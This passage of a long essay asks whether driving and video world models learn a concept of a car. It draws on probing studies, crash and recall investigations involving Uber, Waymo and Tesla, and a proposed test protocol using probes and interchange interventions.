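where p⁻ and p⁺ are the total momentum before and after the impact, and m_i and v_i⁻ are each vehicle's mass and earlier velocity. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits an identical parked car. If both move off at 5 m/s, the total momentum stays at 15,000 kg·m/s and J is 0. If the moving car stops dead and the parked one doesn't move, J is 1.

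A car that drove straight through the parked car at 10 m/s would also score 0, since the total momentum would not change, and it would pass the team's energy check too. Chen and colleagues also measure whether each vehicle keeps its identity. A tracking program labels the vehicle in each frame, and they add the squares of the shares of time it has each label. A car with one label for 30 frames and another for 10 scores 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, where 1 is perfect. This can detect cars that merge or change into each other, but it might miss a car that drives through another if the tracker never confuses the two.

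Researchers found that models which generated realistic-looking crashes often broke physical laws badly. This is not surprising for models trained on ordinary driving, where vehicles hardly ever touch. A model could learn perfectly from such recordings that cars stay apart, yet have little or no basis for predicting what happens when two are about to collide.

It is also easy to mistake missing evidence for missing permanence. Zhang, Cui and colleagues recorded a simulated drive in which a red car came out of a side street. They then gave a driving model only the video from before the car appeared, with the instruction that the ego vehicle should accelerate. The model generated a street without the red car. They explain that the model predicted

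p(Y | H, a′), although the question was about p(Y_a′ | H, F⁺),

where H is the earlier video, a′ is the new action and F⁺ is the recording of what happened next. The model never received F⁺, so it had no way to tell that a car was coming. A fair test of permanence has to show the car before hiding it.

### A wrong map or a wrong turn?

A model that generates an impossible video may still represent the objects in it. Researchers have debated the same issue for networks trained on taxi routes, where internal representations are easier to check.

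For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa's team trained transformers on taxi journeys in Manhattan, written as lists of directions, to predict the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. The predicted turns were legal nearly 100 per cent of the time. But the map the team reconstructed from the networks' routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The networks also often allowed different onward routes after two journeys that had reached the same intersection. On this test, where a perfect score is 1, a network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and one trained on random routes scored 0.50.

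Detours disrupted the network trained on shortest routes far more than the one trained on random routes. Replacing 1 per cent of the first network's turns with other legal ones cut its share of valid journeys from 99 per cent to about two thirds. The second still completed 74 per cent of its journeys validly when random turns replaced three quarters of its choices. Careful human driving is more like the shortest routes than the random ones, and more like championship Othello than random play.

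In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activity inside the network trained on random routes and found a good map. They could identify 99.6 per cent of the intersections from this activity with at least 90 per cent accuracy. When they made the activity represent an intersection next to the destination, the network continued as if it were there. When they made the activity represent an intersection and then gave the network a turn, the representation of the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 76.6 per cent of the streets tested.

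They attribute the network's illegal turns to losing track of its position on this map. The network stores 4,516 intersections as overlapping patterns across 1,600 numbers. On unusually long or odd journeys, the signal for the present intersection weakens and signals for other intersections interfere with it. Removing this interference reduced the probability of an illegal turn by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the kind of failure. The analysis did not cover the network trained on shortest routes, which may still have a bad map.

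In the map, intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations, so confusing two of them often does no immediate harm. Vafa and colleagues had found in 2025 that Othello networks similarly got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. A bus with a hatchback hidden behind it and a bus with nothing behind it also look the same in the next frame, so a video model might represent the two scenes almost identically until the difference affects what it has to predict.

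Recent work also finds that video models contain information about physics that their output doesn't show. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that researchers could tell whether a video was physically plausible from the internal activity of diffusion models, even though those models generated impossible videos themselves. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) reports that linear probes could read speed, direction and momentum from three such models, and that pushing the activity along a probe's direction changed how objects moved in the generated video.

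The models stored this information in the part of their activity that corresponds to the object's place in the image. This looks like a representation of a thing with properties, not just a moving pattern spread over the screen. But when a car is behind a bus, its place in the image shows the bus, so a probe for the hidden car's position would be a much better test of permanence than a probe for a visible car's speed.

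### Does the prediction target make the difference?

V-JEPA predicts abstract descriptions and Kang's models predict pixels, but I don't think this difference alone explains why V-JEPA seemed to learn objects while Kang's models matched cases. Kang's models had to generate a correct video, whereas V-JEPA had the easier task of giving a higher score to the impossible one of two videos. Kang's models also trained on a few coloured shapes, while V-JEPA trained on varied everyday scenes. And if diffusion models contain a signal of physical plausibility that doesn't reach their output, part of V-JEPA's advantage may come from how researchers tested it. Garrido and colleagues say their results don't rule out that pixel prediction can lead to an understanding of physics.

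The taxi task gives another reason for caution. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the task with networks that also learn to predict their own next internal state. But it found that making the networks deeper was itself a substantial improvement, and it used journeys that needed less long-range planning, so a better result would not be due to the prediction target alone.

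Also, a model may match cases and still have a concept. Matching by colour turns a red square into a ball, but a model that matched new scenes to earlier ones by what is moving, how fast, and what it has gone behind would show the hatchback reappearing in the right place. It matters which properties the model compares, and Kang's results show that these can be badly wrong when the training videos don't vary enough. Demanding that a model never break a physical law would be too strict. *World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that present video models don't enforce such laws as hard constraints, but people's expectations about traffic probably don't either.

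There is fairly good evidence that some models trained on general video learn that objects are permanent, but only weak evidence that they learn objects are solid. There is less evidence of either for driving models, because the tests with traffic mostly measure motion and crashes, and the tests with hidden objects mostly use balls and cups. Driving footage shows many cars going behind something and coming out again, so I see no reason why a model couldn't learn permanence from it. Solidity is harder to learn because the footage contains almost no collisions.

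Even a video model that tracked hidden cars perfectly would help a vehicle only if the planner used that information. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a model that turns five frames from a front camera into an internal summary and passes it to a planner. It compares the planner with and without the summary, using the same training data and budget. This is a sound way to measure what the video model adds, but a better score would not necessarily mean that the planner was using information about other cars. The five frames also reveal the vehicle's own speed, and planners have done well on similar tests with little else. If a car were hidden before the last five frames, the model would have no image of it.

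## What do mistakes with unusual vehicles show?

Critics usually argue from crashes rather than from a network's internal activity. Marcus, for example, supported his comparison with a lookup table by mentioning a Tesla that had driven into a parked jet. But a vehicle can hit something because a sensor missed it, a learned detector misread it, a programmer wrote a bad rule, or the planner gave good information too little weight. What a crash reveals about the network's concepts depends heavily on which of these caused it.

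### The woman with the bicycle

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the software's records. Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away, and the system reported no sensor failure during the trip. The table shows how the software classified her.

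| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stays still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | follows the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and unknown object, alternating | follows that lane or stays still |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | follows the lane to the SUV's left |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stays still, partly in the SUV's lane |
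| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's path |

Each time the label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions. It needed at least two positions to calculate a velocity, and each new label left it with one. It then relied on assumptions about what things with that label usually do, such as that vehicles and bicycles in a lane follow the lane and unknown objects stay still. None of these assumptions allowed for something moving across the road. The right label might not have been enough either, because the software didn't include crossing outside a crosswalk among pedestrians' possible goals. It could predict such a crossing only if it kept tracking someone as a pedestrian.

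At 1.2 seconds before impact, the SUV was about 23 metres from her and travelling at 19 m/s. To stop in that distance, it would have had to brake at about 8 m/s² (a = v²/2d). Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and had programmed the software to wait a second before braking in case of a false alarm. The operator, who was supposed to take over, had been streaming a television show on her phone.

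The software failed badly at tracking objects over time, since it treated one woman as a new object each time her label changed. But this was a design decision, and Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, which could help even if the classifier didn't improve. The classifier's confusion may show a flaw in what it had learned, although it could choose only vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", and a person walking beside a bicycle fits two of these. The crash is therefore weak evidence about end-to-end networks, and better evidence against designs that treat an object as new when its label changes.

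### The pickup, the jet and the billboard

In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup a few minutes apart, because the tow truck kept driving after the first collision. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion, due to the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck, and doesn't mention any failure to detect the pickup. This fits the idea of a stand-in that works as long as vehicles move the way they face. However, Waymo doesn't explain whether the assumption was in a learned forecaster, in a rule, or in the way the two were combined. Waymo began installing a fix nine days later, but this doesn't settle the question, because a team can patch a rule or retrain a network in that time.

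Two cars running the same software misjudged the same towed pickup in the same way, minutes apart, so the cause was probably a stable feature of the software and not a momentary lapse. If a tired driver had misjudged the pickup, a second driver would probably not have made the same mistake minutes later.

In April 2022, a Tesla in Spokane, Washington, drove into the tail of a small jet and kept pushing. Its owner was using Summon, a feature that brings a parked car to its owner at low speed. There seems to be no official account of the cause. The tail of such a jet sticks out well above the ground, so sensors in the bumper could have missed it. A detector trained on road users might have had no label for it, or the planner might have treated the space under the tail as free. Without knowing which of these happened, we can learn almost nothing from this case about the network's concepts, though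 critics often cite it.

The billboard case comes from *AI's challenge of understanding the world* (Mitchell, 2023). A Tesla owner reported that his car kept stopping at one place for no apparent reason. He then noticed a billboard there that showed a sheriff holding up a stop sign. *GPT-4 is all talk and not much understanding, says this AI expert* (Huckins, 2024) dates the owner's video to April 2021. As with the jet, the evidence is an owner's report, not an investigation, but the repeated stops at the same place make it plausible that the billboard caused them.

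The detector correctly found a stop sign in the picture, but it couldn't tell a sign from a photograph of one, which is part of sameness across appearances. Tesla's software at the time combined learned perception with a planner written largely by programmers, so a rule to stop for every detected stop sign would have made the car stop. A network trained on whole drives might avoid this mistake because human drivers don't stop for such billboards. But it would need enough examples, and billboards with stop signs are rare.

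Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks more broadly that current AI systems seem to lack the rich mental models people have. These models reflect the causes of events, and people use them to simulate the results of an action and to plan in unfamiliar situations. She accepts the Othello network as a proof of principle, but objects that a humanlike model of the game would also include the rules and adapt to new variations of them. The billboard supports her claim that networks have not formed such models, but she considers it an open question whether existing methods can produce them.

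### School buses and a hidden police officer

Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 involved a vehicle that the software had recognised. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars were stopping or had stopped for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, but then drove on too early. The software was designed to keep the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August 2025 changed how it predicted the intentions of other road users, which sometimes caused it to treat the car as blocking the bus and move it. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

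The fault was therefore in prediction and in the planner's priorities, although it isn't clear from the filing which of these parts Waymo had trained and which it had programmed. A person would see that the driver of a bus with its stop arm out isn't trying to leave. The software either didn't link the stop arm to the driver's intentions or let something else override that link. Either way, it did badly at connected properties. Waymo's remedy was to stop the cars from prioritizing clearing the way over staying stopped, which would help even if the prediction remained wrong.

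A later incident in Austin shows that a car's outward behaviour can mislead observers about the cause of a mistake. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports in its preliminary findings that a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on 12 January. The car then sent a query to a remote human assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The decisive mistake was the assistant's, although to a bystander this looked like another car that didn't understand school buses.

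In the clearest new case of 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a police officer but did not keep obeying the signal once the officer was hidden from view. The officer was directing traffic by hand in May and had signalled the car to stop. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and once the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove on without permission and hit a vehicle that had been out of view, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on Waymo's filing. Waymo found that its software had not adequately kept the officer's command in force while the officer was hidden. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed an update for this on 6 November.

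A person in the car's position would assume that the officer was still there and that the order still applied. The software had recognised both the officer and the signal, so it did not fail to identify something unusual. But it is again unclear whether a network lost the information or a programmed rule let the command expire. A system could also handle an officer's instruction badly once the officer is out of view, yet still track hidden cars well.

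Other recalls from the same year also distinguish recognising something from acting on it. In April 2026 a Waymo car detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes Waymo cars' entry into closed motorway work zones to wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", which leaves open whether the planner or perception was at fault.

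Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* argues that there is a pattern of repairs that don't last. Later events support this view. Tiền Phong counts 11 more entries into closed lanes in October and November, and The Straits Times reports that most of the school-bus violations in a new federal inquiry came after Waymo's remedy. We expect someone who learns to keep out of one closed lane to keep out of the next, so repeated failures of one kind are more troubling than a single strange crash. But at least some of the repairs weren't meant to teach the software anything. After the flood, for example, Waymo first changed its maps and its weather restrictions. If such a repair fails, the company may just have set the wrong limits on where and when the cars drive.

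A better example of missing knowledge may be the rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold back traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused the first time he met one, but he slowed down and stayed behind because the police obviously weren't trying to race him. A Waymo car tried to get past one. Hogan used what he already knew about police cars to respond correctly in a new situation, much as drivers do with the towed pickup. No technical account explains why the Waymo car didn't.

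### Familiar vehicles at odd angles

The cause of a road incident is hard to establish because so many parts of the driving system are involved, but experiments on image classifiers isolate one part. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2019) rendered three-dimensional computer models of familiar objects, including a school bus and a fire engine, at random angles and positions. The classifiers recognised these objects easily in ordinary poses but got about 97 per cent of the possible poses wrong. They could label a school bus on its side a snowplough with high confidence. When the team retrained a classifier on odd poses of some objects, it improved greatly on those objects but much less on others of the same kinds.

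Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, tested how context affects object detection. They pasted an elephant into a picture of a living room and moved it around. In some positions the detector missed the elephant, and in others it mistook it for something else. The elephant could also affect what the detector reported about unchanged objects elsewhere in the room.

Both results suggest that the classifiers of that period were poor at identifying the same thing across different appearances, and the first also suggests that they were poor at applying what they had learned to new cases. The results fit Marcus's prediction that mistakes cluster where the training data never varied, because photographs of buses nearly always show them upright. But the classifiers had learned from labelled photographs, treating each one separately. They never saw a bus go through a bend,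 as a network trained on driving video does, so the results don't show what a network can learn from driving footage.

Newer networks do better, though unevenly. Abbas and Deny (2023), in *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, tested 38 networks and found that accuracy dropped by an average of 29.5 percentage points when objects were in unusual poses. The best network, trained on about 300 million images, dropped by 14.5 points. Network design made little difference compared with the amount of training data.

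In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues found that most of the vision networks and vision-language models they tested were still fragile when objects appeared in unusual poses. Google's Gemini 1.5, now an old model, was the exception and did very well, which is enough to show that the weakness isn't inherent to neural networks. When the team gave people very little time to look at the pictures, their accuracy fell to the level of the networks. These people obviously had the concepts, but they needed time to apply them to an odd view. A network that steers a car decides in a single quick pass, so some of its mistakes may have a similar cause.

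### Asking only whether space is filled

Engineers have responded to the limits of label sets in two main ways. One is to stop requiring a label. An occupancy network divides the space around the vehicle into small blocks and estimates, for each block i, the probability oᵢ that something fills it. Tesla presented a version that works from cameras in 2022. If a planned path passes through n blocks, and one treats the blocks as independent, the chance of hitting something is

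P(hit) = 1 − (1 − o₁)(1 − o₂)…(1 − oₙ).

For three blocks with probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.6, this gives 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.4, or about 63 per cent. The planner would reject the path whether the third block contained a car, a sofa or the tail of a jet.

Many versions also estimate how the contents of each block are moving. Such a system could have detected that something was crossing the road in Tempe without determining whether it was a bicycle. It could also have measured that the towed pickup was moving away, despite its headlights. The concept of a car is largely unnecessary for an occupancy network to avoid solid things already in view.

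A list of filled blocks is much less useful for anticipating what will happen. A parked car with somebody in the driver's seat fills the same space as an empty one, and a wall may fill much the same space as a lorry that is about to pull out. The pickup will swing wide in a bend because a tow truck is pulling it, but the list doesn't represent that connection. A plastic bag can also fill a block without being worth braking for. An engineer can train the network to predict which blocks will be filled in three seconds, but to do this well it has to distinguish things that move from things that don't. The training therefore favours learning something like a concept of a car, this time without a label. The school bus would still be a problem, because the space beside it was free and the cars had to stay out for other reasons.

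### Rare objects from the web

The other response is to supply far more knowledge of objects than driving data contain. CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), trained on 400 million images with their captions from the web. One network turned a picture into a list of numbers u, and another turned a caption into a list v. Training increased the similarity

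s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

for captions that belonged to the picture and reduced it for captions that didn't. To classify a new picture, one compares it with several descriptions and picks the most similar. A parked jet might score 0.31 with "a photo of a small jet" and 0.22 with "a photo of a car". Nobody has to add "jet" to a label set or record a jet in traffic.

This lets a driving system recognise more kinds of things, and vision-language models can also supply some of the connected properties that an occupancy network lacks. But models trained on web data learn shortcuts of their own. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) showed that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when somebody stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it. The Tesla made a similar mistake with the billboard, since both systems treated a representation of an object as the object itself.

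Knowledge in one part of a system may also not affect how it drives. For example, Alpamayo wrote that it should stop, but its plan hardly changed. If knowledge from the web does affect the planner, that would refute the claim that neural networks cannot have the concept of a car. But it would not show that a network can learn the concept from driving data, because the network would have learned most of it from captions.

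### From a mistake to a missing concept

The school bus case in Austin gives a reason to doubt the critics' inference from a mistake to a missing concept. Five drivers passed the bus while its stop arms were out, and a human assistant wrongly answered that it was not a school bus with active signals, but nobody would conclude that these six people had no concept of a school bus. They may have been inattentive, unaware of the law or in a hurry. Having a concept means being able to recognise something and draw conclusions about it, but applying it on a given occasion also takes attention, time and a decision to act on those conclusions.

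Driving software can fail in the same ways. The car that drove into the flood had detected the water, and the cars that passed school buses had started to stop for them. In both cases the software had the relevant information, but that information didn't determine what the car did. These failures still count against the software on use in decisions. But a system that recognises a bus and then gives it too little weight has a different fault from one that can't recognise a bus, and needs a different repair.

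The way we hear about mistakes weakens the inference further. Suppose that a system with a good concept of a car mishandles 1 in 1,000 unusual vehicles, and a system without one mishandles 1 in 100. If each meets 1,000 such vehicles, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, for the first and almost 100 per cent for the second. A report of a mistake is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely if the system lacks the concept. These numbers are invented, but a large fleet will sooner or later produce a video of a strange failure, whatever its networks have learned. We could learn more from mistakes if we knew how many similar vehicles the fleet handled correctly, but companies seldom publish that.

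Mistakes are more informative when they repeat under the same conditions, as they did with the pickup and the billboard. Even then, they are evidence about the whole system, of which the network is only one part.

### From a good record to a concept

Even accurate safety statistics don't measure whether a network has learned concepts, although defenders sometimes argue that cars with good safety records must understand traffic. Waymo's figures are impressive, but they are the company's own comparisons. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company's safety chief put its rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians at one twelfth of the human rate. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives other company figures from about the same time: 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 91 per cent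 fewer with serious injuries. In November 2026 Waymo still maintained that its cars did better than comparable human drivers.

Unusual vehicles barely affect such averages. When Waymo reported the two collisions with the towed pickup, its cars had driven just over 10 million miles without a driver. They have since driven more than 200 million. If they met one such pickup every 10 million miles, they would have met about 20 in the first 200 million. If they had hit all 20 as gently as the first, injuring nobody, the injury rate would be the same. The known school-bus violations behind the 2025 recall didn't affect the injury rate either, because none led to a collision.

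Much of the safety may also come from things that don't require a concept of a car. Waymo's cars have lidar and detailed maps, operate in a limited area, and have no human driver who might get tired or look at a phone. A system can also prevent many crashes by keeping a safe distance from every solid object, which requires only the object's distance and closing speed.

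## How would one test whether a driving model represents what a car is?

A laboratory that trains its own driving network could run one test for each of the five criteria for having a concept of a car. Researchers have already built most of the tools and tried parts of the procedure on existing networks.

Before training a network, the laboratory should write down how it would expect three hypothetical networks to behave. A storing network responds to each scene with whatever suited the most similar recorded scene. A shortcut network relies on a cue that usually accompanies vehicles, such as a dark patch under a large shape. An abstracting network represents vehicles as a kind of thing with typical properties, and uses that representation to plan. Real networks are probably mixtures of these, but without written predictions, researchers could easily make almost any result fit the view they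 already favour.

| Criterion and test | Storing network | Shortcut network | Abstracting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application to new cases: meet a vehicle type missing from all training data | Succeeds only if a similar recorded scene called for the same response | Succeeds if the new type has the usual cue | Does nearly as well as with familiar types |
| Sameness across appearances: apply a "vehicle" probe to the missing type | Probe does no better than one trained on raw pixels | Probe fails on examples that lack the cue | Probe works without any single cue |
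| Persistence over time: hide a moving car | Activity soon carries no trace of the car | Represented position stays where the car vanished | Represented position moves on at about the car's speed |
| Connected properties: turn a towed pickup round | Forecast matches an ordinary pickup facing that way | Forecast follows the direction the pickup faces | Forecast follows the tow truck |
| Use in decisions: exchange the activity for a car and a car-sized box | Plan changes erratically or not at all | Plan stays the same, because the sizes match | Plan changes to suit the new object |

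### Keeping one vehicle type out of training

Suppose the laboratory chooses horse trailers. It has to remove them from the driving recordings, the simulated scenes and any pictures or captions used in pretraining. If 500 of a million clips show a horse trailer, a search tool that finds 95 per cent of them misses 25. People should therefore check the clips that the tool marked as uncertain.

The laboratory should also train a second network on the same data with the horse trailers left in. If both networks do equally badly with horse trailers, the trailers are difficult even for a network trained on them, and the missing examples don't explain the first network's failure.

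Small experiments of this kind already exist. *Point Cloud Segmentation of Agricultural Vehicles using 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) left one tractor model at a time out of the training data for networks that pick out vehicles in laser scans. On a scale where 1 means perfect overlap with the true outline, one network scored 0.760 on tractor models it had trained on and 0.727 on those it hadn't. But each network had trained on other tractors, so this test is much easier than leaving out tractors altogether.

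*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is the closest existing test for driving decisions. It uses 100 pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an unfamiliar obstacle or an animal in place of a pedestrian. Across seven trained driving models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8 per cent on the altered routes. A programmed driver with full information about the simulated world completed 95.3 per cent of the altered routes, so nearly all of them were drivable.

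Some of the failures look like those of a shortcut network. Two of the models were more likely to detect animals with clearly visible, humanlike legs, such as deer, and often missed pigs and crocodiles. The score of a planner called PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0 when the team removed the traffic cones from a construction site but left the large warning sign, even though the planner received the exact position of every object.

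A test is of little use if the training data already contain the answers. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports a driving score of 28.6 for a planner trained with data from the test town, and 13.4 for a version trained without it. *Lao Siji* (2026) notes that 68 of the 100 test routes in one of its benchmarks share logs with the training data. Gerstenecker and colleagues forbid training on their new scenes but allow any pretraining, because it is impractical to trace what data a large model was pretrained on.

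This is a serious problem for vision-language models, whose web training data almost certainly include horse trailers. One solution is to design a vehicle that has never existed, and so can't be in any training data, perhaps a three-wheeled van with an egg-shaped body, and to confirm that people recognize it as a vehicle when they first see it. But testing whether driving data are enough to learn the concept requires a network trained from scratch on such data.

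### Does "vehicle" carry over?

The next step is to train a linear probe on the network's internal activity to tell vehicles from other things. The vehicles might be cars, vans and caravans, and the other things sheds, skips and billboard photographs of cars. The laboratory then tests the probe, without further training, on horse trailers and on sheds of the same size. If the network represents vehicles as one kind of thing, the probe should classify both correctly.

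Horse trailers look rather like caravans, so a probe might succeed by matching shapes. The laboratory should therefore train the same kind of probe on the raw pixels, a baseline like the one Jeon and colleagues used, and another on an untrained network of the same design. Only the improvement over both is evidence about what the trained network learned.

A probe can also learn the task by itself. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, invented a second task that the network can't have prepared for. Their probes sorted words into 45 grammatical categories using the activity of a language network. For the control task, they gave each word a random category and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can only learn such labels by memorising them word by word. They define

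selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real categories and 71.2 on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0. A more complex probe scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The two did about equally well on the real categories, but the complex probe could learn almost any labels, so its success is much weaker evidence about the network.

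In a driving version, every model of car and every kind of shed would get a random label, "vehicle" or "other", and keep it in all scenes. A probe that learns these labels nearly as well as the real ones is too powerful. Testing the probe on horse trailers adds a stronger safeguard, because memorising the label of a particular hatchback doesn't help it classify a type it wasn't trained on.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks as unnatural because their random labels are fixed. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but has only one label in the control, so the best model for the task only memorises labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how briefly the correct labels can be written down using the network's activity, which avoids having to tune the probe. Either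 control tasks or description length would work for a driving model, provided the laboratory chooses the method in advance.

A probe for vehicles could score well by detecting location, because vehicles are usually on the road and objects such as sheds are not. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models, where a probe might only detect how far the model has got in its reasoning. One of its controls gives every position a fixed random label, and another shuffles the real labels among cases at the same position. A driving laboratory could run the same controls, using the cells of a grid around the ego vehicle as positions. The test should also include cars parked in gardens and skips standing in the road.

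### Hiding a car

To test for persistence, the laboratory needs two simulated videos that end with identical frames. In one, a hatchback drives behind a row of parked lorries. The other never contains a hatchback. Any difference in the network's activity at the end must come from its memory of earlier frames.

Suppose the hatchback is 4 metres long, travels at 5 m/s and passes behind lorries that form a 30-metre screen. Seen from the side, it is fully hidden for (30 − 4)/5 = 5.2 seconds. A probe trained on other hidden cars estimates the hatchback's position after one, three and five seconds. The estimate should move 10 metres between the first two readings. If it stays where the car disappeared, the network has stored the car's last visible position and does not represent a car that is still moving.

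Another reason to use a linear probe is that a more complex one could read the car's last position, speed and time out of sight from the network's activity and calculate the present position itself. A linear probe can't multiply speed by time, so the network has to do more of the calculation.

Two hatchbacks that look alike would make the test harder. If one drives behind the lorries and an identical one comes out a second later, it can't be the same car, because the first would need more than five seconds to come out. A network that keeps track of individual cars should still represent the first car behind the lorries.

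Zhang and colleagues have already made part of what this test needs. For their benchmark of how world models predict alternative outcomes, they created 186 cases in CARLA by running the same simulated world more than once. They also recorded versions in which the critical event never happens. In their main type of case, a vehicle emerges from a side street. This could become a test of persistence if the camera filmed the vehicle before something hid it.

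### Turning the towed pickup round

To test whether the model connects a vehicle's properties, researchers can change one property and check whether the forecast changes only where it should. The direction a pickup faces is a good property to change because it usually indicates where the pickup will go, unless it is being towed.

The test needs four versions of a scene in which everything is standing still as a traffic light turns green. The pickup faces towards the ego vehicle or away from it, and it is either free or hooked to a tow truck that is about to drive away. If the pickup were already moving, a network could forecast its path by extending the motion, without connecting anything. Let F be how far away from the ego vehicle the network expects the pickup to move in the next three seconds. The laboratory computes

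D = [F(away, free) − F(towards, free)] − [F(away, towed) − F(towards, towed)].

As an invented example, suppose an abstracting network forecasts +6 and −6 metres for the free pickup and +6 metres for both towed ones. Then D = 12 − 0 = 12. A shortcut network that always follows the facing direction forecasts +6 and −6 metres in both situations, so D = 12 − 12 = 0. A network that ignores facing direction also gets 0, but its individual forecasts distinguish it from the shortcut network.

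The training data should exclude only vehicles towed backwards. It should still include ordinary towing, with the pickup facing forwards, because nobody could work out what a tow truck does without ever having seen one. If the network outputs only its own path, the laboratory can use a probe for the pickup's future position or design the scene so that the correct path depends on where the pickup goes.

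A network might fail this test because it doesn't recognize which way the pickup faces. When Gerstenecker and colleagues parked familiar cars at unusual angles, two of the models often output the angle at which CARLA normally parks them. The laboratory should therefore first use a probe to check that the network represents the pickup's orientation.

### Exchanging a car for a box

Probes can find information that a network never uses, so the test of whether a driving model uses information in its decisions relies on interchange interventions. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains these with a network that adds three numbers. A researcher suspects that one part of the network holds the sum of the first two. They run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and save that part's activity. They then run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the part's activity with what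 they saved. If the suspicion is right, the output should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Random damage to the network would hardly ever produce that specific wrong answer.

One test uses two matching driving scenes. In the first, a car sits in a driveway with somebody at the wheel and its front bumper level with the kerb. In the second, a wooden box of the same size stands in the same place. A careful driver slows for the car, which may pull out, but passes the box at normal speed. Researchers run the network on both scenes, then run the box scene again, replacing the activity that represented the box with the activity that represented the car. If the network uses what it represents about the car, it should now plan to slow down. The reverse swap should make it drive past the car without slowing.

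The result can be scored as the fraction of the difference between the box plan and the car plan that the exchange produces. If the network plans to cover 30 metres in two seconds with the box, 22 metres with the car and 24 metres after the exchange, the score is (30 − 24)/(30 − 22) = 0.75. Some networks start each plan from random noise, which could make a chance difference look like an effect. To prevent this, *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026), which measures such shifts in robots, uses the same noise in the original and altered runs.

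Other swaps serve as controls. Swapping a white car for a blue one, or one stretch of hedge for another, should leave the plan almost unchanged. The training data should also contain large boxes, or the network may react to the box only because it is unfamiliar.

A stricter version would test whether the network represents *what* the object is separately from *where* it is. If the saved activity comes from a car 30 metres away and the box is 20 metres away, exchanging only the kind of object should produce the plan for a car at 20 metres. Since this information is probably spread over many units, the laboratory would have to exchange particular directions in the activity rather than whole units. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method for searching for such directions and scoring them by the proportion of exchanges after which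 the network does what the hypothesis predicts. A long enough search may find directions that work by luck, so the score should come from scenes not used in the search.

It can be difficult to know which activity to exchange. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that some end-to-end networks keep separate representations of other road users, the ego vehicle and the map, which makes the choice easier. In other networks, the representation of a car may be spread over much of the activity. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) exchanged activity in vision-language models that had been shown objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. Exchanging it only at the last position in the sequence, a common choice in work on language models, left 90 to 98 per cent of the answers unchanged. Exchanging it across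 the whole sequence gave very different results. If a driving model's plan doesn't change, the laboratory may therefore have exchanged the wrong activity.

### Checking for copies

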